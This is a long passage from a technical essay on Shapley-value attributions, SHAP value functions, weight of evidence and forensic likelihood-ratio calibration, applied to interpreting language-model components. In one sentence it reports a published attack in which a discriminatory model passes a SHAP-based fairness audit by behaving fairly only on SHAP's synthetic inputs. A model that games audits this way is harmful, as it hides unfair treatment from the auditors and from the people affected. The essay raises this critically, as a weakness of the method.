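In the network where P reads Q's output, each component has a total effect of 3 nats, although the log-odds is only 3 nats. The direct contributions add up to 3 nats, but Q's is zero. Many other pairs of numbers also add up to 3, and the fourth premise requires a reason for preferring one of them. The usual candidate is a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. It gives the only division that meets a short list of conditions.

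### The formula and its conditions

A game in this sense has a set $N$ of $n$ players and a value function $v$, which gives the result that any subset of the players would achieve without the rest. Imagine that the players arrive one at a time in random order, and that each gets credit for the change in value on arrival. A player's Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

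Here $S$ is a set of players already present and $|S|$ is their number. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly those players come before player $i$.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) set out the conditions for Shapley values in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. The players' shares must add up to the value of the full group minus the value of the empty group. Two players who always add the same amount get equal shares, and a player who never changes the value gets zero. The last condition, additivity, requires that if we add the value functions of two games with the same players, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of their shares in the two games.

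We can treat each piece of evidence from the earlier examples as a player and the weight of each subset as its value. With two pieces, each piece's Shapley value is the average of its contributions over only two orders.

| Piece of evidence | Decibans if counted first | Decibans if counted second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness, or full copier | 6.02 | 0 | 3.01 |
| Witness, or half-time copier | 6.02 | 1.76 | 3.89 |
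| Either of two bits that agree | 0 | 9.54 | 4.77 |
| Death in bed, with linked illness | 4.26 | −1.76 | 1.25 |
| Ground-floor bedroom, with linked illness | 10.00 | 3.98 | 6.99 |

The half-time copier's 3.89 decibans equal 0.90 nats, the same as the logistic regression's term for each identification. When the witnesses disagree, the Shapley values are +1.39 and −1.39 nats, but the regression's terms are +0.90 and −0.90. Both pairs add up to the correct total of zero, since the testimonies cancel.

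### From log-odds to weights of evidence

Let the players be the features $x_1,\dots,x_n$ of one case, and let the value of a subset be the log-odds of $H$ for someone who knows only those features:

$$v(S)=\log\frac{P(H\mid x_S)}{P(\neg H\mid x_S)}=\log\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}+W(H:x_S)$$

The second step is Bayes' rule. When feature $i$ joins, the prior log-odds cancel, and the chain rule turns the difference into a conditional weight:

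$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=W(H:x_i\mid x_S)$$

Each step is therefore the weight of evidence that the feature provides to someone who already knows the features in $S$. The Shapley value is the average of these weights over all orders. With no features known, the log-odds equal the prior log-odds, so the bars exclude the prior and sum to the total weight of evidence. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) prove this result for credit scoring in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, where $H$ is the hypothesis that an applicant will default.

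However, an average of weights need not be the weight of any piece of evidence. The full copier's 3.01 decibans correspond to a factor of 2 after an identification and 1/2 otherwise. For an innocent suspect, the average factor is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.8, which fails Turing's check because it is not 1. The average can never exceed 1, because each conditional factor averages 1 when the hypothesis is false, and a Shapley value combines these factors by a geometric mean, which never exceeds their ordinary mean. An average above 1 would therefore still indicate an error. But the fifth premise, which requires each bar to be the weight of one component's output taken alone, is false of Shapley values whenever the evidence overlaps.

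Sudjianto and Burakov measured the overlap in artificial credit records, for which they could compute the true probabilities. They sorted the features into six groups, such as late payments and installment debt. They summarized each group's evidence as its average weight among defaulters minus its average weight among everyone else.

| Method | Installment debt (nats) | All six groups (nats) |
|---|---|---|
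| Each group by itself | 0.68 | 4.56 |
| Each group given the other five | 0.01 | 1.43 |
| Shapley value | 0.24 | 2.51 |

The whole record contributed 2.51 nats by this measure. The separate weights of the feature groups add up to nearly twice that, because several groups reflect the same financial stress.

A feature's Shapley value can reflect its statistical relationship with other features as well as its direct influence on the outcome. When Sudjianto and Burakov removed the direct influence of installment debt on default in a follow-up calculation, the debt's average Shapley value among rejected applicants fell only from 0.129 to 0.116. About nine tenths of the original value therefore came from the information that installment debt provides about the other features.

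### What common SHAP settings compute

SHAP, the software that popularized Shapley values in machine learning, usually defines the value of a subset of features as the model's average output when those features keep their actual values and the others vary. If the model outputs log-odds, SHAP averages the log-odds. Weight of evidence requires averaging the probabilities and then converting the result to log-odds, because the probability of $H$ given part of the record is the average of its probability over the possible values of the rest.

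Sudjianto and Burakov illustrate the difference between averaging log-odds and averaging probabilities with a missing feature that makes the log-odds 0 or 4 with equal chance. The average log-odds is 2, or odds of 7.4 to 1. The two probabilities are 50 and 98.2 percent, and their average is 74.1 percent, which is a log-odds of 1.05, or odds of 2.9 to 1. Someone who does not know the feature's value should use the second odds.

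Averaging log-odds changes the result even for naive Bayes, where every feature has a known weight. *Efficient* formulas exist for that case: *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier* (2023) uses log-odds as the value function partly because their additive form gives an exact answer without any sampling. As Lemaire and Clérot (2026), in *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*, write it, with $w_i$ a coefficient that is 1 in ordinary naive Bayes,

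$$\phi_i=w_i\left(\log\frac{P(x_i\mid H)}{P(x_i\mid\neg H)}-\text{the average of this term over the population}\right)$$

The average is rarely zero. In the earlier example, a positive test result is worth 3.91 nats and a negative result is worth −0.68, and the average is 0.49. Subtracting it gives Shapley values of 3.42 and −1.17, so both results look about half a nat less favorable to the hypothesis than they are.

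This shift can reverse a sign. Suppose a single feature puts a third of all cases at log-odds of 0, a third at 1.5 and a third at 4, and we explain a case in the middle group. The answer depends on what we average and on which scale we report it:

| Value function | Shapley value of the feature |
|---|---|
| Average probability | +5.1 percentage points |
| Average log-odds | −0.33 nats |
| Log-odds of the average probability | +0.31 nats |

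Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found such disagreements between explanations of a model's probability, its log-odds and its accept-or-reject decision. The explanations differed in the signs of the contributions and in which feature ranked first. The paper concludes that a model has no unique Shapley explanation.

In this example, Shapley values computed from probabilities have the right signs but distorted sizes. Suppose the prior odds are even and two independent pieces of evidence add 2 and 4 nats to the log-odds. Their Shapley values in log-odds are 2 and 4, because each piece adds the same amount in either order. In probability, their Shapley values are 20 and 30 percentage points. The first piece would have received 38 points on its own, so its value depends on the second piece even though the two are independent.

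### Rules for a missing feature

A model needs a full set of inputs, so an analyst must decide how to fill in the features treated as absent. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) distinguishes three rules. The conditional rule averages over the missing values that occur with the known features in real data. The interventional rule draws the missing values without regard to the known ones, and the baseline rule takes them from a single reference case.

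The clerk's duplicated column provides a test. Each pair of coefficients below gives the same log-odds of 1.39 after an identification.

| Coefficients | Conditional Shapley values | Interventional Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 1.39 and 0 | 0.69 and 0.69 | 1.39 and 0 |
| 0.69 and 0.69 | 0.69 and 0.69 | 0.69 and 0.69 |
| 5 and −3.61 | 0.69 and 0.69 | 5 and −3.61 |

The conditional values describe the evidence in the columns, which is the same for all three models, while the interventional values describe how each model uses the columns. To compute the interventional values, the analyst has to run the model on artificial records in which the columns disagree, because no real record has columns that disagree.

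*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that generalizes examples like this one. When features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. Faithful rankings then differ between models, so a ranking method can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves some pairs unranked.

Critics of the conditional rule object that it gives credit to features the model doesn't use. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of a model that squares one feature and ignores another. In a rare case where both features equal 5, the output is 25 and the average is 2.5, and the conditional rule gives each feature half the difference, or 11.25. The paper also describes a model trained to predict the progression of diabetes. The model used three of ten features, but the rule gave nonzero scores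 to the other seven. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives a case where an unused feature scores as high as one the model relies on.

This is a serious fault when auditing the model's formula, but it is correct when asking about evidence. The copier's testimony is evidence of guilt to someone who has not heard the original witness, whether or not the model uses it. Kumar and colleagues note that the conditional rule also has a practical use, because it can reveal a feature that stands in for race or another protected trait even if the model picks up that trait from other features.

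The conditional rule, however, can give uninformative scores when feature values are unique in the data. If no other patient in the records has exactly the same blood pressure, knowing that value identifies the patient. When this is true of every feature, whichever comes first in an ordering gets all the credit, so averaging over the orderings gives every feature the same Shapley value. Sundararajan and Najmi produced this result in their diabetes model by adding a tiny amount of noise to the data. Smoothing helps, but the scores then depend on how much smoothing the analyst applies.

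The interventional rule avoids that difficulty but relies on the model's behavior on impossible inputs. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this, in which a model that discriminates on real records looks fair because it behaves fairly on the artificial ones that SHAP generates. They also point out that KernelSHAP, the best-known algorithm, is defined in terms of conditional values but draws the missing features as if they were independent of the known ones. A typical SHAP chart of log-odds therefore differs from weight of evidence both in how it fills in missing features and in the scale on which it averages.

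Sundararajan and Najmi recommend the baseline rule and prove a uniqueness theorem for it that refers to the model itself. The rule never credits a feature the model doesn't use, but it requires a baseline, and the contributions depend on which one is chosen. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, one rejected applicant scored 1.76 nats worse than a broad sample of applicants who had just passed. Late payments contributed 1.87 nats to that gap and credit-card debt contributed −0.07. When the applicant was compared with passing applicants who had similar records of late payment, the gap was almost the same, but late payments contributed 0.61 and card debt 1.14. Switching between these two kinds of comparison group changed the leading reason for 32 percent of rejected applicants.

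### More than two answers

When there are more than two classes, the usual practice is to explain each class against all the others. Lemaire and Clérot do this for naive Bayes, and they also assume that the features are independent given "any other class". Johnson's theorem nearly rules out that assumption for a useful classifier with three or more classes.

Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, explain the whole distribution at once. They add two distributions by multiplying them class by class and rescaling the result to sum to 1. For example, adding a contribution with proportions 1 : 2 : 1 to the distribution (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Bayes' rule combines a prior with likelihoods in the same way. A feature's Shapley composition is its average contribution under this kind of addition.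 Noé and colleagues prove that it is the only quantity that satisfies symmetry, linearity (a broader form of additivity) and adding up to the prediction, when these properties are restated for this kind of addition.

They applied the method to a classifier of three iris species. For one flower that it labeled *versicolor*, petal width had the largest composition, with a magnitude of 1.27 in log-ratio units, followed by petal length with 1.02. Petal length moved the prediction from *setosa* toward *versicolor* but hardly affected the case for *virginica*, which is hard to see in three separate charts.

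The log-ratio of two entries in a composition is the Shapley value for the log-odds between those two classes, so one composition contains the chart for every pair of answers, and the charts are consistent with one another. In a language model, adding a feature's contribution to the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" to its contribution for "No" over "Maybe" would give its contribution for "Yes" over "Maybe". The values still aren't weights of evidence, because Noé and colleagues average log-ratios rather than probabilities. Their algorithm also assumes that the features are independent, and they adjust its estimates to add up exactly.

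### The two normalized components again

The players can also be parts of a network. In the first version of the example, P and Q write independently, and the value of the empty stream is again set to 0. P adds 5 nats if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, while Q adds 0 if it comes first and −2 if it comes second.

| Method | P | Q | Sum | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scale | 3 | 0 | 3 | How much of the final preference does this output make up? |
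| Removal one at a time | 3 | −2 | 1 | What would change if only this output were missing? |
| Shapley value, scale recomputed | 4 | −1 | 3 | What does this output add, averaged over orders? |

Q's Shapley value is lower because Q shrinks P's effect, and the two Shapley values still sum to the log-odds. If the empty stream's value were 1 nat instead of 0, both Shapley values would be half a nat lower.

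The uniqueness theorem gives one split for each value function, so it doesn't settle the fourth premise in favor of 4 and −1. The numbers 3 and 0 are also Shapley values, for a different value function. If we define the value of a set of components as the sum of their outputs, projected onto the answer's direction and divided by the real scale of 5, then P adds 3 and Q adds 0 in every order. The published chart, like any chart of direct contributions, shows the Shapley values for a value function in which the scale never changes.

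In the version where P reads Q's output, a third option is to compute Shapley values by running the network with only some of its components. Neither P nor Q can produce any log-odds alone, so each gets 1.5. This removes the double counting in the total effects, which are 3 for each component, and treats P and Q as joint contributors, like the two bits.

Shapley values also lack a convenient property of direct contributions, that the bars for a layer's neurons add up to the layer's bar. Suppose we split P into two identical heads, each writing (1.5, 0). The network still computes the same function. But with three players and the scale recomputed, Q's Shapley value is −1.75 instead of −1, and the two halves of P get 2.37 each, or 4.75 together. Q's value is more negative because Q often joins when only half of P is present, and it lowers the log-odds more in that case.

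Kumar and colleagues made this objection about features, noting that adding an exact copy of a feature to the data changes the other features' scores even when the model's predictions stay the same. In the witness example, adding a second full copier would reduce everyone's share from 3 decibans to 2 and raise the copiers' joint share from 3 to 4. Similarly, an analyst who treats each neuron as a player can assign a layer a different total from one who treats each layer as a player.

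### Objections to the averaging itself

Some critics reject Shapley values even where the treatment of missing features makes no difference. Kumar and colleagues criticize additivity, the condition without which the others would allow many ways to split the credit. They quote a game-theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" and see little meaning in the sum of two games. For log-odds, the sum does have a meaning. Suppose two witnesses each testify about a face and about a car, and the two subjects are independent given guilt and given innocence. The weights for the face and the car then add, and additivity requires each witness's total credit to be the credit for the face plus the credit for the car, which I find reasonable.

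Their example of a product of independent inputs, each averaging zero, is harder to answer. The average output is zero unless all the inputs are known, so every input gets the same share, even if one is far larger than the rest. The two bits get equal shares for the same reason. The evidence doesn't favor either bit, but the scores don't help someone who wants to know which input to change.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this complaint. The theorem covers every method that satisfies two conditions. The scores must add up to the output minus its average, and when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature must get the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks,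 no test based on a feature's score is guaranteed to do better than guessing on questions about what happens near the actual input, such as whether raising the feature would raise the output.

The reason is easiest to see in a model with one feature, whose score must be the output minus the average output. If we change the model's output only for patients very different from this one, the average moves, and the score can take any value even though the model treats similar patients exactly as before. Kumar and colleagues give the example of the function $2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The function has an average of 0 and reaches its maximum of 2 at $x=1$. The score there is +2, but increasing $x$ lowers the output.

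The guarantee covers the worst case, so real networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets and tested how well attribution methods predicted whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing. Gradients and LIME, which depend only on the model's behavior near the input, could do better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance. The theorem has exceptions, including linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering such questions directly by changing the feature and running the model again.

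This is a problem for anyone who reads a Shapley value as a forecast, which is how the third premise interprets a bar. It is less of a problem for reading the value as evidence, because a weight of evidence compares the observation with what else might have been observed, including very different cases, and doesn't predict the effect of a small change in the input.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, object that exact Shapley values can be zero for a feature that determines the prediction and nonzero for one that is irrelevant to it. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use a model with two features, each either 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever the first feature is 1. If the first is 0, the output is 3/2 when the second is 1 and −1/2 when the second is 0. They explain the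 output when both features are 1.

| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 3/4 |
| First only | 1 |
| Second only | 5/4 |
| Both | 1 |

The first feature raises the average by 1/4 when added first and lowers it by 1/4 when added second, so its Shapley value is 0. The second feature's Shapley value is 1/4, although changing that feature could not have changed the output.

*The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the flaws entirely to the value function, not to Shapley's formula, and proposes a value function based on whether fixing a set of features guarantees the prediction. If sets that guarantee the prediction are worth 1 and all others 0, the first feature scores 1 and the second 0. This works for a yes-or-no question, but a set of components that guarantees "Yes" counts the same whether the log-odds are 0.1 or 10, so this value function can't divide 2 nats of evidence among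 the components.

The zero is a correct average of two opposite effects, as is the small positive value for the death in bed. Showing the range across orders next to each average would reveal the opposite effects in both cases.

### The cost for language models

Mindful Modeler's blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* applies the method to prompts by treating a language model as a classifier whose classes are tokens. The players are the prompt's tokens, and the analyst switches one off by deleting or replacing it. The post's example explains the log-probability of "No" as the first token of the answer to "Is this the Krusty Krab?". The prompt has eight tokens, so an exact calculation takes 256 runs, one for each subset, which is close to the post's suggested minimum of a couple of hundred. Explaining a six-token answer takes six such calculations and yields 48 scores.

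Deleting words is a version of the baseline rule, and it produces sentences that nobody would write. The conditional rule would instead fill each gap with words that plausibly fit and average the model's probabilities. As with single logits, explaining the log-odds of "No" against "Yes" would also be better than explaining the score of "No" alone.

Every extra token doubles the number of subsets, so the Shapley values for long prompts have to be approximated. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images, and treats pieces of the question and the image as players, often thousands of them. It uses FastSHAP, which trains a second network to predict the Shapley values and then shifts the predictions so that they add up to the right total. The sum is therefore exact even if the individual scores are inaccurate.

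*TokenShapley* (2025) avoids sampling by using a nearest-neighbor model, which predicts a token by looking up similar passages and seeing what came next. Exact Shapley values for this model are fast to compute, but they describe the language model only as far as the two models agree.

The amount of computation needed for components' Shapley values depends on the value function. The 1,057 components of the smallest Llama-2 have about $10^{318}$ subsets, so an analyst would have to sample orders in which to add the components. If only the final normalization is recomputed, each step takes just a few operations on stored vectors. If the later layers are recomputed too, a thousand sampled orders require about a million partial runs of the model for a single prompt.

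The value function that would support the fifth premise is the hardest to estimate, because it needs the probability of the true answer given the outputs of each subset of components. Sudjianto and Burakov had to fit 62 regressions for six groups of features. The chart about 91 and 7 has only four bars, so there are only 15 nonempty subsets, but each regression would take thousands of numbers as input and need many questions with known answers. The Shapley values would also add up to the evidence in the components' outputs, which equals the model's log-odds minus the prior only if the last step of the network turns those outputs into a correct probability.

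## Forensic likelihood ratios as a test of model contributions

Forensic examiners often have to tell a court how strongly a finding supports one account of events over another. They now have written rules for doing this with a likelihood ratio. We can apply the same rules to the fifth premise, which treats each bar in a chart as a log likelihood ratio.

### What an examiner settles before giving a ratio

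The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015) gives the example of a burglar who leaves a large fresh bloodstain at the point of entry, and a suspect who claims never to have been there. The examiner first writes down two propositions that can't both be true, that the blood came from the suspect and that it came from an unknown person. The likelihood ratio then compares how probable the DNA results are under each. If nobody can formulate an alternative, examiners should state that they are not reporting on the value of the findings.

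The current international standard, *Forensic sciences* (ISO 21043-4, June 2025), uses the same ratio and applies to all forensic disciplines. *The Trojan Horse of ‘Impossibility’* (Kotsoglou and Biedermann, 2026) quotes the standard's central clause, which requires examiners to assess the ratio of the observations' probabilities under the two propositions in each pair. The standard also requires methods to suit their intended use, but only recommends supporting them with validation studies.

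ENFSI wants examiners to fix the propositions before they see the results, since someone who already knows the results could pick a convenient alternative, such as "he has nothing to do with it", that might maximize the ratio. An analyst charting direct contributions can easily do something similar by looking at the logits before choosing the rival answer. In the Colosseum example, the choice of rival answer determined which head looked important.

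Examiners must also state the background information they relied on, because every probability depends on it. Good gives an example from a debate about whether courts should hear that a murdered woman's husband had beaten her. The lawyer Alan Dershowitz had argued against it because few men who beat their wives go on to murder them. Good replied that the court also knows that somebody murdered the wife. From that fact and Dershowitz's own statistics, Good put the odds of the husband's guilt at about 10 to 1 before any other evidence.

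The probability of the findings under the alternative also depends on who or what else could have produced them. If the alternative is "another unknown person", the examiner needs to know how common the DNA profile is in the relevant population. Using the wrong population can change the ratio greatly.

The propositions must also address the question in dispute. ENFSI describes a victim whose clothes carry two rare fibers that match the suspect's jacket. This supports the claim that the fibers came from the jacket. But if the jacket sheds heavily and the alleged attack would have left many fibers, finding only two may be evidence against the attack. Bars in a chart can mislead in the same way. Suppose a head's bar averages +3 when the true answer is "Yes" and +0.5 when it is "No", with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A bar of +1 pushes the model toward "Yes", but it is much more likely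 when the true answer is "No", so its log likelihood ratio is −1.9.

The examiner reports the ratio and leaves the prior odds and the verdict to the court. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), which gives guidance for England and Wales, recommends a standard warning that strong support for a proposition doesn't make it more likely than not. The prosecutor's fallacy confuses the strength of support for a proposition with the probability that it is true.

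The table applies these requirements to the late heads' bar of +1.6 in the chart about 91 and 7.

| Requirement | For the bloodstain | For the late heads' bar |
|---|---|---|
| Two propositions | The suspect's blood, or someone else's | "Yes" against "No", though it is unclear what these are claims about |
| Background information | Circumstances of the burglary | What the observer already knows about the question and the other components |
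| Relevant population | People who could have left the stain | A set of questions, which the chart doesn't specify |
| Separation from the prior | The court supplies the prior odds | The prior may be spread over all the bars |

### What the numbers mean in words

A bar of 1.6 nats corresponds to a factor of 5. On ENFSI's illustrative scale, a factor between 2 and 10 is "weak support", and "strong support" starts at 1,000, or 6.9 nats. On the Regulator's scale, a factor between 3 and 10 means the observations are "slightly more probable" under one proposition, and a factor below about 3 is no help. Even if every bar in the chart were a correct likelihood ratio, only the late heads would exceed the Regulator's threshold of about 3.

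Examiners can overstate the strength of their evidence. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* reports that most examiners described one pair of face images as giving "strong support" for the images showing the same person, although the calculated likelihood ratio was about 27. That would be "moderate support" on ENFSI's 2015 scale. Calling a bar in a chart "the main evidence for Yes" carries a similar risk, since the largest bar may still be small.

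The international standard also allows categorical opinions, such as that a bullet came from a particular gun. Examiners may give one when they judge that it would be "impossible to obtain the observations if any alternative proposition were true", which makes the likelihood ratio infinite. Kotsoglou and Biedermann object that examiners rarely compare a bullet with more than a few guns, and silently dismiss every other gun in the world. They accept that the criterion is logically correct, but argue that examiners can't show that a case meets it unless there are few possible sources and the examiners can check them all.

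Comparing two tokens also leaves out most of the alternatives, but the chart shows which two it compares. ENFSI notes that a likelihood ratio gives no information about propositions other than the two it compares, and that both of those could be false.

### Why a score is not a likelihood ratio

Morrison, Elliot and colleagues (2025), in *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences*, favor methods that are transparent, reproducible, resistant to cognitive bias, and calibrated and validated under the conditions of real casework. A chart of direct contributions is transparent and reproducible, and an examiner's bias cannot affect its arithmetic, but the chart is not calibrated.

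Many forensic programs produce scores that are not likelihood ratios until someone calibrates them. A program that compares two voice recordings might produce a similarity score of 0.9, which doesn't show how often recordings of two different people would be just as similar. If 30 percent of same-speaker pairs and 3 percent of different-speaker pairs get that score, its likelihood ratio is 10. If both speakers have a common accent and 15 percent of different-speaker pairs with that accent get the score, the ratio is only 2, assuming the same-speaker rate is still 30 percent.

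To convert scores into ratios, researchers collect many pairs whose origin they know and model the distribution of scores in each group. A common choice is logistic regression, which finds the constants $a$ and $b$ in

$$\log \mathrm{LR} = a + b\times\text{score}$$

With equal numbers of same-source and different-source pairs, the regression's log-odds equal the log likelihood ratio. Otherwise, researchers subtract the log of the ratio of same-source to different-source pairs from the log-odds.

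*Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016) tests such conversions on a simulated population whose true ratios are known. Logistic regression gave ratios reasonably close to the true ones when the scores reflected both how similar the two samples were and how typical they were of the population. Another approach, which modeled similarity scores for the numerator and typicality scores for the denominator, did not come particularly close. The conversion therefore can't make up for a poorly chosen score.

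Neural networks need these checks too. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) uses a neural network to compare glass fragments by their chemical composition. In all 21 training runs, the network's ratios were better calibrated than those from a raw maximum-likelihood model. In the worst run, moderate ratios were well calibrated, but very small and very large ones were miscalibrated. Errors in extreme ratios are hard to detect because few test cases have such ratios, and they matter most because extreme ratios influence a court most.

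### Checking the ratios against known answers

A likelihood ratio is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies. *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (2025) explains that a ratio of 20 should occur 20 times as often when the first proposition is true as when the second is.

The standard overall measure is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or $C_{llr}$. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) uses it to test whether two texts have the same author:

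$$C_{llr}=\frac12\left(\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{i}\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{1}{\mathrm{LR}_i}\Big)+\frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{j}\log_2\!\big(1+\mathrm{LR}_j\big)\right)$$

The first sum covers the $N_s$ pairs by the same author and the second the $N_d$ pairs by different authors. The penalty is 0.014 for a ratio of 100 in favor of the true proposition and exactly 1 for a ratio of 1, but it rises to 6.7 for a confident mistake, such as a ratio of 100 in favor of the false proposition.

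A perfect system has a cost of 0. *Calculating LRs for presence of body fluids from mRNA assay data* (2022) notes that a system that always reports a likelihood ratio of 1 has a cost of 1, so anything lower improves decisions. The median run in the glass study had a cost of only 0.0225 because chemical measurements separate glass from different sources unusually well.

Researchers can split the cost into a discrimination loss and a calibration loss. The discrimination loss is the cost that remains after the best possible rescaling of the ratios that keeps them in the same order, and the calibration loss is the rest. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) warns that neither loss alone shows whether a system is good. For example, a system that always reports a ratio of 1 is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it never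 favors either hypothesis.

A Tippett plot shows the individual ratios. It has one curve for each proposition, and the curve's height at a given value is the proportion of cases under that proposition whose log likelihood ratio exceeds the value. The curves show how often the system favors the wrong proposition and by how much.

The results of both tools depend on the test cases. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) recommends test data that resemble the conditions of the case as closely as possible. A program validated on long emails may give badly calibrated ratios for short text messages. Likewise, an analyst who calibrates a head's bar on questions about divisibility can't assume the calibration holds for questions about geography.

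The cost equals the cross-entropy loss, in bits, of a classifier with even prior odds. Pretraining minimizes a version of this loss over the whole vocabulary, so it pushes a model's total log-odds toward calibration, but it doesn't do the same for each contribution to that total.

### Whose likelihood ratio it is

Examiners often lack good statistics and rely partly on experience. *R v T* (2010) made this a public controversy. At a murder trial in England, an examiner had compared a shoe mark with the defendant's shoes and multiplied factors of 5 for the sole pattern, 10 for the size, 2 for wear and 1 for damage. The product was 100, which the examiner described in the report as moderate support, without showing the calculation. The Court of Appeal considered the shoe statistics too uncertain for such a formula and quashed the conviction. It did not object to likelihood ratios for DNA, which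 have a firmer statistical basis.

Many forensic statisticians replied that the likelihood ratio was the right framework even with poor data, and that examiners should deal with poor data by showing their reasoning. *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* lists the organizations that endorse the framework, including Britain's Royal Statistical Society. ENFSI allows examiners to use subjective probabilities if they express them as numbers, document the basis for them and disclose how far research supports them.

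Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, raised a different objection in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Evidence* (2017). Under Bayes' rule, jurors multiply their own prior odds by their own likelihood ratio. Lund and Iyer argued that the theory does not let jurors substitute an expert's ratio for their own, and that experts should show how much the ratio varies across a wide range of reasonable models. A lawyer in Australia used the argument in court 11 days after the paper appeared.

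In *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018) agreed that jurors must form their own ratio, but denied that anyone had proposed otherwise. They say the expert explains the reasoning behind a ratio, the other side cross-examines the expert, and the jurors accept, modify or reject the result. They also rejected the idea that the expert's ratio estimates a "true value", because a ratio describes someone's state of knowledge and only the propositions are true or false.

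*What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* takes the opposite position, that the ratio has a true but unknown value once the examiner has chosen the propositions, the population and the type of measurement. On this view, the examiner estimates the ratio from samples and should report how precise the estimate is. Either side could use Good's proposal to give each imprecise weight a normal distribution instead of a single value. If the weights are independent, their sum is also normal.

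Under the Regulator's guidance, the precision of a reported likelihood ratio depends on the quality of the data. With good data, examiners report ratios of 10 or more to two significant figures and smaller ratios to one significant figure. With limited data, they report only an order of magnitude. When they have only experience to rely on, they express the ratio in words, and nobody may convert those words into a number.

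The disagreement over whether each likelihood ratio has a true value matters less for a model's components than it seems to. A head can't explain its reasoning under cross-examination, so its contribution can count as an expert's opinion only on the strength of its track record. Gittelson and colleagues themselves cite calibration and validation studies as the reason experts' ratios are not arbitrary. Calibration is a property of many ratios together and doesn't require each one to have a true value, so both sides can ask for it.

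### Which hypothesis a contribution is about

The likelihood ratio of a bloodstain is easy to interpret partly because the stain could have had a different DNA profile. But the network calculates a head's output from the prompt, so anyone who has the prompt and the model's weights can work out that output in advance. For that person, the output has a probability of 1 whether the true answer is "Yes" or "No", so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it provides no evidence beyond the prompt.

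A head's output can be evidence only for an observer who sees it without seeing the whole prompt, or who can't work out what the prompt implies. The same is true of similarity scores, which a program calculates from the recordings. Both are summaries of other evidence. Good calls a summary sufficient if it has the same weight as the original evidence for every pair of hypotheses. Most summaries lose information, and on average a summary can't provide more weight for the true hypothesis than the original evidence does.

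The observer also needs a hypothesis, and at least three kinds are possible.

The obvious hypothesis is a fact about the world, that 91 is divisible by 7. Because this is true in all circumstances, we can't ask how often the head would produce a given output if it were false. We instead consider a set of questions, such as "Is this number divisible by 7?" for every two-digit number. The likelihood ratio then compares how often the head produces its output when the true answer is "Yes" with how often it does so when the true answer is "No". A different set of questions can give a different ratio.

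Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token of a text, whether or not the text is true. If people online often get a certain kind of question wrong, a head that detects such questions can provide good evidence that the next word is "No" even when the true answer is "Yes". For a model that has only been pretrained, the hypothesis that best fits the log-odds is therefore about which token comes next, and the relevant population is the training data or new text that resembles it.

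In Wang and colleagues' study of forbidden words, forbidding the model to say "Paris" greatly lowers the odds of that word but is not evidence against Paris being the capital of France. Their log Bayes factors therefore make sense only as evidence about which word comes next.

After post-training, a model's answer is often better described as a choice of action than as a prediction. When Zeng and colleagues asked whether a model would reply in French or English, no fact made French correct. The log-odds measured how strongly the model favored one action. Good insisted that a weight of evidence should depend on probabilities and not on utilities, which measure how desirable outcomes are. But much post-training uses rewards, which are utilities.

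The effect can be calculated for a common type of training, which maximizes reward while penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the average rewards for two answers, the ideal final log-odds are

$$\log\frac{p_A}{p_B}=\log\frac{p^0_A}{p^0_B}+\frac{r_A-r_B}{\beta}$$

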